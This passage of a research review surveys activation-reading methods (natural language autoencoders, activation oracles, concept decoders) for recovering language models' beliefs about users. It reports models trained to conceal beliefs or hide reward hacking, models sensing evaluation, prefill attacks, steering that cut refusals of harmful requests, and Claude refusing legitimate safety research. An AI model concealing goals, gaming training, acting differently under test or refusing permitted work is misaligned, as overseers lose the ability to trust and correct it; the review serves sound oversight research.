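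Anyone removing personalization must also decide which adaptations are unwanted. A child who asks for films should probably get films suitable for children, and Yan and colleagues warn that suppressing the age direction could remove this protection. They regard their edit as a test of what causes the model's behaviour, not as a fairness tool ready for use. They also point out that someone could add the same direction to strengthen the stereotyping.

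Methods that automatically follow a user's preferences can bring back the inferences that removal is meant to prevent. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a direction from how a model's replies change after a user asks for revisions, such as a shorter answer. The method averages this change over the user's past conversations and adds it when the model answers something new. In tests with 40 simulated users, a judge model preferred the best steered answers to unsteered ones by a margin equivalent to winning about 80% of comparisons. Wang and colleagues also tested another user's direction and the reversed direction as controls, and they report that the gains depended on using the right user's direction with the right sign.

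But the simulated users were language models playing people from public LinkedIn profiles, and the judge relied on the same profiles. The profiles described people's careers but not how they like their answers, so the "preferences" in this test were partly a model's guesses about what someone with a given career would want. The direction would be much easier to justify if the revision requests came from real users.

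## General-purpose activation readers and what they reveal about users

The methods described so far can find only the beliefs about users that someone has thought to look for. A probe covers one attribute, the compressed user vector covers 13, and a LatentQA decoder needs a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a reader that needs neither a list of attributes nor a question. Researchers at Anthropic developed it and used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release.

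### From an activation to text and back

A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation vector *h*, the residual stream at one token, and writes a description of it, *z*. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimizes the squared distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

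Here $AV(\cdot \mid h)$ is the range of descriptions the verbalizer might write for *h*, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild *h* from a description *z*. The activations don't need labels, because a description that omits something important makes the reconstruction worse.

The researchers scale every activation to length one and report the *fraction of variance explained*:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

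where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Both models start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, which the researchers replace with the activation at the model's input. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's own activations come from reading a description, so a final learned mapping has to convert them into the original activation.

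An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude snippets of text that broke off at random points and asked for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this warm start, the reconstructions already explained 30% to 40% of the variance. The verbalizer's descriptions therefore begin as one model's guesses about what another is "thinking", which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

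Reinforcement learning then improves the verbalizer, which writes several descriptions of each activation. Training makes the descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns at the same time from the same descriptions. Nothing in the loss requires readable text, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial way of writing. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

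That figure doesn't reliably show whether a description includes the user model. The loss treats every direction in the activations alike, so a belief that shifts them only slightly could be in the missing 20% to 40%, even if it strongly affects the answers. A description can also identify a vector without explaining its content well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's independently developed version of the method, in which the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than that decoder did.

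### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentator's blog post, describes one transcript in which Claude replied in Russian. The user, who was in distress, had written in English at three in the morning and mentioned a mother asleep in the next room and a glass of vodka.

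The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian before the seemingly obvious cue, the word "vodka", appeared. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", Claude still replied in Russian. The descriptions suggested that Claude was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker and that their first language was "really" Russian.

The researchers then compared five transcripts in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. In all five, the descriptions consistently named the language of the eventual reply long before Claude wrote anything in it. They almost never named other foreign languages, so a general tendency of the verbalizer to mention languages doesn't explain the result.

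Because the belief was so persistent and often appeared before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected the training data. If the data contained many Russian prompts translated into English with their answers left in Russian, a model would learn to search an English message for faint signs of the user's "real" language and to answer in that language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them.

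This is the clearest case in which an activation reader revealed a belief about users that nobody had set out to find. The faulty data are strong evidence because anyone with access can check them without trusting the autoencoder. But they confirm the cause of the behaviour better than the exact content of the belief. The same data could have taught Claude that a message was a translation from Russian, or just to prepare a Russian reply, and the descriptions would probably mention Russian in each case. Editing the activations to represent a native English speaker, then checking whether the reply is in English, would help distinguish these possibilities.

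In this case, the method was used to explain a failure that people had already noticed, and Claude switched languages in all five transcripts. To use the descriptions as a warning, a company would also need to know how often they mention a foreign language before Claude answers in English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbalizer's mention of Russian carries more weight because nobody prompted the verbalizer. A decoder asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may produce a plausible answer from the question alone.

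### Tests with known answers

To evaluate the descriptions more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests of whether the descriptions conveyed information that the researchers expected an activation to contain. They report that the descriptions reveal user traits that can be inferred from the context, such as gender or occupation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models.

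Some of the improvements from reinforcement learning were small. Opus 4.6's autoencoder went from 83% to 86% on a classification test, so it already had most of that ability after the warm start. It did best on four of the five tests even though it explained less variance than the two Haiku autoencoders. The comparison is rough because the subject models differ, but it is another reason not to equate good reconstruction with informative descriptions.

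The researchers designed these tests to compare autoencoders, and they expect that a language model with access to the full text would score well on all of them. For user traits, these tests probably also share the weakness of the synthetic tests of the LatentQA decoders, which could not separate the model's belief from the truth. The same weakness affects a test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages, because the subject model, Qwen3 8B, may have assumed the wrong native language for a writer.

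### Confabulation

The descriptions also contain plainly false claims, which the researchers call *confabulations*. When Claude read a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. When Claude was writing a rhyme, the verbalizer quoted an introductory line that did not exist.

To find out which claims deserve trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text and had Haiku 4.5 split its descriptions into individual claims and check each one against the text. The results support two rules of thumb:

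- Trust themes more than details. A claim that the text concerns Korean history is more likely to be true than a claim that it names a certain king, and a supposed quotation deserves still more suspicion. Most false claims were at least related to the text.
- Trust claims that recur. The researchers compared the description at the last token with those at the preceding ones, over the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true.

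They also tried using the reconstructor to check descriptions for false claims by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to verify any single claim. With more training, the rate of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got worse.

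The language-switching case satisfies both rules, because "Russian speaker" is a broad theme and recurred throughout the transcript. But the rules come from claims about the text, which someone can check against the transcript. Claims about what Claude believes can't be checked that way, and it isn't known whether the same rules work for them.

Recurrence filters out the verbalizer's random inventions but not its stereotypes, which is a particular problem for reading user attributes. The same verbalizer reads every token, and neighbouring activations have much in common, so a systematic error would recur just as a true claim does. If the verbalizer associates weightlifting with men, it might report a male user at every token of a message about the gym, whatever the subject model represented about the user's gender. Comparing the descriptions with those for a neutral conversation, as Neplenbroek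 and colleagues did for probe readings, would not remove this error, because the neutral conversation would not trigger the stereotype. A better check would be to change the subject model's belief without changing the text and see whether the description changes.

### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar for another belief, Claude's suspicion that it is being tested. That suspicion might have made Claude more cautious with the recognized researchers in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

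For each transcript, they produced descriptions at 50 random tokens of Claude's response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

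Nobody can observe the belief directly, so the researchers changed things that should strengthen or weaken it. They steered Opus 4.6 toward and away from the idea of being tested, and awareness in the descriptions rose and fell accordingly. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered this awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although several of the drops were small enough to be noise. The steering result is more useful because steering comes closer to changing the belief directly.

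These measurements can compare conditions, but they can't show how strongly Claude suspects a test, because the share of "aware" transcripts depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. They can also miss beliefs. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail someone, Claude's suspicion of a test appeared more often in its own writing than in the descriptions. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of this gap, but even descriptions of the tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

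*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers' descriptions included the word at only 14% to 27% of positions. The absence of a user's nationality from a few descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't inferred one.

Reading every token would help, but each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. A probe needs only one multiplication per token and attribute, so a company could run probes on all its traffic and generate descriptions only for cases that need explaining.

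Another way to find what matters is to have the verbalizer describe the difference between two sets of activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted an original model's activations from those of a copy trained to conceal a word. The verbalizer named the concealed word for most of the copies they tested. The same method might work for users. Anthropic could subtract Claude's activations for an unknown employee from those for a famous colleague and have the verbalizer describe the result. A description that mentioned a test would support a different explanation of Claude's caution than one that mentioned an expert reader.

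### Steering by editing the description

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so it also offers a way to steer a model. The researcher takes the verbalizer's description, changes a few words, and passes both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results becomes the steering direction:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

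where $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit relative to the activation. Using the difference, and not the edited reconstruction itself, keeps the parts of *h* that the description failed to capture.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the descriptions included that word before the model began the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then applied the resulting edit at a single token. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were clumsy.

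The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might only have made that word more likely. The next experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit. Nothing in the description was about answering with an odd number, so the edit apparently changed what Claude took to be rewarded. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public service.

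Neither experiment changed a belief about the user. The evidence about the Russian replies came from the altered prompt and the training data, and did not include an edit from "Russian speaker" to "English speaker". It is therefore unknown whether this method can correct a user model.

The gradient edits by Choi and colleagues may have exploited quirks of the decoder. The reconstructor learned to produce vectors that resemble real activations, so its edits are less likely to be meaningless to the subject model. But it was trained only for resemblance, whereas the training of the compressed user vector also took into account whether the model's behaviour changed. Both of the reconstructor's successful edits also changed only one token in one layer, and a belief about the user may be spread over a long conversation. The choice of layer matters as well. Replacing the activation with the edited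 reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used the layer in which earlier work had located rhyme planning.

### Readers that learn from ordinary text and then answer questions

A user who wants to know whether a chatbot has guessed her age needs an answer to that question rather than a page of themes. Two projects from December 2025 trained question-answering decoders on large amounts of ordinary text as well as the kind of question Pan and colleagues used.

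| | Predictive concept decoder | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Subject models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Input | Layer 15, reduced to 16 concepts per token | Full vectors from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model |
| Training on text | Predict the next 16 tokens | Predict up to 20 tokens before or after |
| Training on questions | 78 user attributes | System prompts and seven yes-or-no tasks, such as judging sentiment |
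| Test about users | Gender and age conveyed by a hidden system prompt | A gender that the model has learned to assume and deny |

The predictive concept decoder is the restricted decoder with which Huang and colleagues found the "Jeff" and "Luis" concepts. Its *encoder* scores each token's activations *a* against the list of concepts, sets all but the highest scores to zero, and converts the result back into a vector for the decoder:

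$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{emb}}$ and the constants *b* are learned. For the first stage of training, the researchers cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama reads the first 32, the encoder compresses the activations of tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16 tokens from the result. The encoder never receives a question, so it has to keep whatever is generally useful. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about users from SynthSys.

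This decoder needed 36 million tokens of web text to match a LatentQA decoder on gender and age, the two held-out attributes. It still did worse after 18 million. A version that used concepts from a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct activations, did poorly, so the encoder had to learn its concepts together with the decoder.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether single concepts capture user attributes. For each attribute in SynthSys, they looked for the concept whose strength best separated two values, such as "married" and "divorced". At first, this separation got worse with more training because many concepts stopped responding to any text, including nearly a third of them by 72 million tokens. Adding a term to the loss kept over 90% of concepts active, and coverage of user attributes then improved with more training text, up to about 100 million tokens.

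The compressed input lets someone inspect the concepts behind an answer, though it doesn't make the readings more accurate. For example, Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself when it refused 50 harmful requests. Llama usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts and responsibility.

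This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on a lot of text. Checking how often it appears on harmless requests would test this. Even a concept that appeared only on harmful requests could reflect that they concern crimes, without causing the refusal. Inspection also takes more work than reading 16 concepts, because each token has its own list, and a 20-token message can involve up to 320 entries.

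### A belief the model denies

*Activation Oracles* describes a decoder meant to answer questions about any activations. Its authors add each activation *v* to a placeholder's own vector *h* after the decoder's second layer:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This gives every added vector the same length as *h*, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers, or differences between activations, without further adjustment. It also discards the vector's original length, so an oracle given the difference between two users' activations could describe a trivial difference as confidently as a large one.

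Training an oracle used about a million examples and took 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3 8B. A natural language autoencoder takes much more compute to train. Reinforcement learning for one on the larger Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s.

One test measured whether the oracle could identify a model's hidden belief about the user. Other researchers had fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B to answer first-person questions as if every user had the same gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The oracle received activations from prompts in which someone tried unsuccessfully to make the model reveal the gender. It identified the gender more accurately than any earlier method based on the model's internals, although it had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

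The result shows that a decoder can expose a belief that a model has learned to deny. But this task is easier than reading an ordinary user model, because training gives each copy a single belief about all users, and the oracle doesn't have to follow cues that differ from user to user. Guessing between two genders would also be right half the time. The researchers tested two versions of the question on separate validation prompts and reported results for the one that worked better.

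When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering oracles for Opus 4.6, rephrasing a question shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points. The oracles also gave confident but made-up explanations, which the researchers found harder to recognize than the verbalizer's errors because they fitted the question. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes part of the weakness of existing oracles to their training data and proposes using better conversations, activations from several layers at once, and text generated by the subject model.

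Anthropic has used an oracle to study how Claude perceives a user's request. The system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 describes legitimate safety research that Claude refused to help with. In one case, the user wanted a tool that would make test prompts look realistic, so that a model could not tell it was being evaluated. Concepts related to harm and deception were active in Claude while it read the request. The oracle's output likewise described a harmful request that called for a refusal.

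One of its outputs, however, attributed the refusal to "the harmful nature of creating malware/backdoor code", though the user hadn't asked for any such code. Like the verbalizer's confabulations, the output had the right theme but an invented detail. An operator who saw that detail on a monitoring dashboard might mistake it for a finding about the user and investigate a safety researcher for writing malware.

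## Whether decoders report a belief or repeat the conversation

Activations retain much of the text that produced them, so a capable decoder could recover the conversation, make its own guess about the user, and report that guess as the subject model's belief. This objection applies to every readout described so far. It is most serious for decoders that are language models, because language models are good at guessing things about people from their writing.

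Suppose a user writes, "I'm buying running shoes for my wife and want a pair for myself too. Which should I get?" Llama recommends men's shoes for the user, and a decoder reads "male" from the activations. Llama may have inferred that the user is a man, and the decoder may have read that inference. But the decoder would also output "male" if it had found a trace of the word "wife" and made the inference itself.

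A decoder that reports Llama's belief and one that repeats the conversation can give different answers only when Llama's belief differs from what a reader of the text would guess. The table shows what each would report in four invented cases.

| Case | Llama's answer presupposes | Decoder that reads the belief | Decoder that repeats the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message above | A man | Man | Man |
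| Same message, but Llama ignores the word "wife" | Nothing | No belief | Man |
| Same message, with activations edited so that Llama suggests women's shoes | A woman | Woman | Man |
| A message without clues, sent to a model trained to treat every user as a woman | A woman | Woman | A guess |

Most tests of decoders resemble the first case. If a decoder only repeated the conversation, a company could get the same information by having another model read the transcript. The decoder would also fail when the subject model held a belief nobody would expect from the text, which is when a monitor is most useful.

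### Answering without the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether decoders provide *privileged* information, which is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They first compared a LatentQA decoder with an ordinary copy of the same model on factual questions from Pan and colleagues' tests of LatentQA, such as naming a country's currency. The copy received the original text and the question but no activations.

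For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder and the text-only model both answered 64% of questions correctly, averaged over six categories. For Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 68% and the decoder 61%. The decoder did better in some categories, such as athletes' sports in Llama (84% against 76%), but the activations gave it no overall advantage, so its accuracy on these questions is not evidence that it reads anything beyond the input.

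Li and colleagues then checked whether activations contain enough of the text for a decoder to answer questions by reconstructing it. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama. That Llama answered 64% of questions correctly on average, compared with 61% for the decoder reading the same layer. Reconstruction would be enough to explain the decoder's scores, but the experiment doesn't show that the decoder reconstructs the text.

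Reconstruction was much less accurate from a single token's activations. This is partly why the yes-or-no training tasks in *Activation Oracles* mostly used single activations. An oracle that receives the whole sequence of activations can solve many of the tasks from the text it recovers. Choi and colleagues' decoders receive the activations of an entire user message, which makes reconstruction easier.

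Anthropic's tests have the same limitation, since a language model given the full text would probably do well on them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also found that the descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the context word for word. Each description has fewer than 500 tokens, so it can't reproduce a long context in full, but a few words are enough to convey a clue about someone's gender or occupation.

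*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes questions that are harder to answer by reconstructing the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part that could not be answered from the text of the first, but might be answered from the first part's activations. Replacing the LatentQA conversations with these questions raised the oracle's score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. In a separate test, an older oracle had to explain why Qwen3 8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given the activations of the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen itself scored when asked the same question with the full text. The oracle's score was 1.26 when it was given only the last token's activations.

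The first result is encouraging, but both of the oracle's scores out of 5 are low, and the comparison with Qwen covers only one task. Researchers could test user models in a similar way by stopping a conversation just before the model recommends shoes and asking the decoder which kind the model will recommend. The test should use messages from which another model reading the same text would often predict the wrong kind.

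### Whose knowledge the answer contains

A decoder can also add its own knowledge to its answers. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, then gave a decoder that had never seen the biographies activations from prompts about those people. When the biographies matched what the names suggest, the decoder named the right country for 72% of people. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the names, the figure fell to 3%, and the decoder's answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled facts the models had learned. With invented names and invented countries, the decoder never named the right country.

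A chatbot might have learned that a person named Ahmed Hassan comes from Italy. If a user gave that name, a decoder that relied on its own associations with the name would report that the chatbot believed the user was Egyptian.

In a reverse test, Li and colleagues trained the decoder, but not the subject model, on facts about invented people. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, because the subject model had no information about them. The LatentQA decoder gave the correct answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten values, but none could have come from the subject model.

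The low scores with shuffled facts may be partly due to the subject models. *Activation Oracles* reports a similar test in which the oracles found the learned fact in about 14% of cases for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained decoder found it in about 5% of cases for the open models. The fine-tuned open models answered open-ended questions about the people correctly more than 80% of the time, but scored close to chance when the same questions required a yes or no. Since their answers depend so much on how a question is worded, these models may not represent the fact at all when they read only the person's name.

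These experiments concern facts stored in a model's weights, whereas a model usually bases its beliefs about a user on the conversation. They are still relevant because a decoder that answers from its own associations with a name could also answer from its own associations with weightlifting or miso soup.

### A belief that the text does not contain

A stronger test removes every clue from the text. It uses the models on which researchers tested the activation oracle. Each model assumes that every user is a woman, or that every user is a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built them with examples of denial and 500 first-person questions about subjects such as health whose answers depended on the user's gender. When a user asks one of them, "Just between us, what's my gender?", it replies that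 it has no such information.

Cywiński and colleagues confirmed that the models had learned the secret by giving them new two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The fine-tuned models did about as well as the original Gemma did when the prompt stated the gender. Without that information, the original Gemma was near chance. The fine-tuned models therefore act on a belief about the user that the prompt never states. A decoder that reconstructed the prompt would reveal only that someone had asked about their gender.

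The researchers also added ten times as many ordinary chat examples to avoid making the secret artificially easy to find. Fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset can leave strong traces in activations even when the model is processing something unrelated. In an earlier draft without these examples, reading activations worked unrealistically well for another of their secret-keeping models.

They then had a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, guess the user's gender using various tools. Some tools need only text from the model being studied. In a *prefill attack*, for instance, the researchers write the first words of that model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. Other tools read the model's activations. One of these, the *logit lens*, converts a middle layer's activations directly into predictions of the next word. The table includes the oracle's later results on the same models.

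| Reader | Needs activations? | Gender identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill attack | No | Over 90% |
| Letting the model write the user's next message | No | Over 90% |
| Logit lens or sparse autoencoder | Yes | Better than reading the denial alone, but less often than the prefill attack |
| Oracle trained only on the LatentQA data | Yes | 91% or 65%, depending on the learning rate |
| Full activation oracle, whole prompt | Yes | 97.0% |
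| Full activation oracle, last ten tokens | Yes | 99.5% |

The oracle's high scores are hard to explain by text reconstruction. They also can't come from prior knowledge of the gender, because the oracle was trained from the original Gemma, without the secret-keeping models' data. An oracle using only the prompt and its own assumptions could not distinguish the model that assumes the user is a woman from the one that assumes the user is a man.

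Anthropic's work includes a comparable success, but the decoder's own knowledge is harder to rule out as the source. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional study of flaws in AI training, and had taught it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer sometimes named the study in its descriptions, even on general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so the information about the study may have come from the verbalizer's own weights.

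The concealed-gender test also has limits. The oracle's training included 48,000 examples about gender, such as whether a text describes a man, so it had practice at finding this kind of information. The test question, which gender was "most likely being referred to," did not mention the user. The fine-tuning may have made everything in the activations slightly more feminine or masculine, and the oracle could detect this without identifying a belief about the user. Cywiński and colleagues found that information from the original model's activations did not help the guesser, so the signal came from the fine-tuning, but it is still unclear what the signal represents.

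Reading the activations was also less necessary here than the oracle's score suggests, because a developer could have discovered this belief with a text-based attack, by writing the first few words of the model's reply. Such attacks may work only when the secret-keeping is simple, since these models learned to deny the secret only when speaking as themselves. Cywiński and colleagues note that models with more robust defences might behave differently.

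### Artificial cues and natural conversations

A probe can also detect a researcher's way of describing users rather than a model's belief about them. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* tests for this problem. Holmov and colleagues wrote explicit cues for every value of their 13 attributes and put them in front of 100 ordinary tasks, producing 15,000 prompts that began with "Hi!" and the cue. They trained one set of linear probes on these prompts and another on natural conversations, then tested each set on both kinds of text. The scores are macro-F1 for probes on the full activations.

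| Subject model | Trained on cues, tested on cues | Trained on cues, tested on natural text | Trained on natural text, tested on cues | Trained on natural text, tested on natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The cue-trained probes scored almost perfectly on cues but lost more than half of that score on natural text. Holmov and colleagues conclude that artificial cues can produce activations quite unlike those that occur when a belief forms naturally. If so, a near-perfect score on invented users is weak evidence of how a dashboard will perform with real ones.

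But the two sets of probes also had different labels. The label for each artificial prompt was the attribute the researchers put into the cue, while the labels for natural conversations were the model's most probable answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. The test on natural text also used these answers as labels, which favours the probes trained on them. Those probes could learn the model's habitual guesses, including those it makes only because the question requires an answer. A probe trained on the artificial prompts would score lower for missing these guesses, even if it recognized every belief that affected the model's advice.

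Labels probably explain only part of the gap. When a user says "I am a woman", the model will nearly always answer "female" if asked the user's gender, so relabelling explicit prompts with the model's answers would change few labels. Choi and colleagues also found that removing artificial examples in which Llama had not followed the cue usually changed their decoder's accuracy only modestly. Relabelling could matter more for attributes such as trust in AI.

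The artificial prompts all follow one template and combine the cues with the same 100 tasks, whereas the natural training set contains 50,000 varied texts. A probe can do well on the template by recognizing the cue sentence, which natural text lacks. The probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on short greetings failed in much the same way on longer conversations. The variety of the training texts may therefore matter as much as their naturalness, especially since more than half of the "natural" texts are adversarial prompts that few ordinary users would write.

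Two further experiments would distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could keep the artificial prompts but replace their labels with the model's own answers. If that closed the gap, the original labels would be responsible. They could also keep the original labels but convey each attribute in thousands of different ways, which would close the gap if the problem were the narrow range of training texts.

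The choice of cue also affects how models behave. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six common ways of conveying a user's background, including names and explicit statements, across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues were highly correlated overall, but the responses varied enough to change conclusions about bias and differences between groups. Weeber and colleagues therefore warn against relying on one type of cue, particularly an explicit one that real users seldom provide.

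Their study examines answers, so it doesn't show that each cue creates a different user model. A name may suggest an ethnicity less strongly than a direct statement does, or it may also suggest an age and social class. In either case, a decoder trained on one type of cue could learn features specific to that type. Choi and colleagues used more varied system prompts, and their decoder transferred to real conversations, at least for gender.

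### Replies to the objection

One reply is to train decoders on the subject model's revealed belief and evaluate them against it, as Choi and colleagues did. In real conversations, their decoder's readings of gender matched Llama's revealed belief more often than they matched the survey responses.

This result is strong evidence that the decoder isn't recovering the truth, but weaker evidence that it isn't repeating the conversation. The decoder is a fine-tuned copy of Llama, so if it reconstructed the text and guessed, it would tend to make the same mistakes as Llama and would therefore also agree with Llama more often than with the survey. The missing control is a copy of Llama that is trained on the same questions but receives the conversation as text. If that copy predicted Llama's revealed belief just as well, a decoder would offer no advantage on ordinary conversations.

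Withholding the system prompt's activations from the decoder, as in SynthSys, helps but doesn't remove the problem. Attention could still have copied traces of the words "mother of two" into the user message's activations, and the decoder could draw its own inference from these traces.

Interventions provide better evidence because they change the activations while the text stays the same. When Choi and colleagues activated Llama's France neurons during a message about kimchi, both the decoder's reading and Llama's answers moved toward France. A decoder that repeated the actual conversation would have kept reporting South Korea. But the edited activations may resemble those for a conversation about France, and the decoder may have reconstructed that conversation.

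Holmov and colleagues went further and measured ordinary behaviour. They found a direction in Llama's user vector that separates users with good and bad intentions. Across 390 prompts, a prompt's position along this direction predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama would refuse it. Moving the activations toward good intentions reduced refusals of an unchanged set of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Changing the user's assumed gender had no more effect than a random edit.

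Holmov and colleagues therefore have evidence that the direction affects Llama's behavior and doesn't just record the text. It is less clear that the direction represents the user. Malicious users tend to send harmful requests, so the direction could represent the harmfulness of the request, and reducing that signal would also reduce refusals. A better test would pair the same request with different evidence about the person, such as a question about a lethal dose from someone who appears to be a nurse or a poisoner. If the reading changed with the person, and editing it made Llama respond to one as it would to the other, the case for a belief about the user would be much stronger.

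Researchers can also check a decoder against other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that features from a sparse autoencoder generally supported their verbalizer's descriptions. They also compared the descriptions with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much individual features contribute to an output. In this test, Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and the attribution graph supported this.

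Agreement between two different methods is evidence against confabulation, since they are unlikely to invent the same detail. It is weaker evidence against the reconstruction objection if both methods only read activations, because both could pick up the same traces of the text. The attribution graph adds stronger evidence because it estimates what influenced Claude's answer. A reader who saw only the arithmetic problem could also have calculated 491, but would not have known that Claude relied more on its own calculation than on the tool's result.

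Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give another argument for reading activations instead of asking the model a follow-up question. A follow-up question lets the model reconsider the whole conversation and combine clues it had not connected before. Their verbalizer receives only a single activation, so they speculate that it has less chance to add its own inferences. If so, when it mentions a user's nationality, that is better evidence that the model had already inferred it, but they did not test this. The argument is also weaker for decoders that receive the activations of a whole message.
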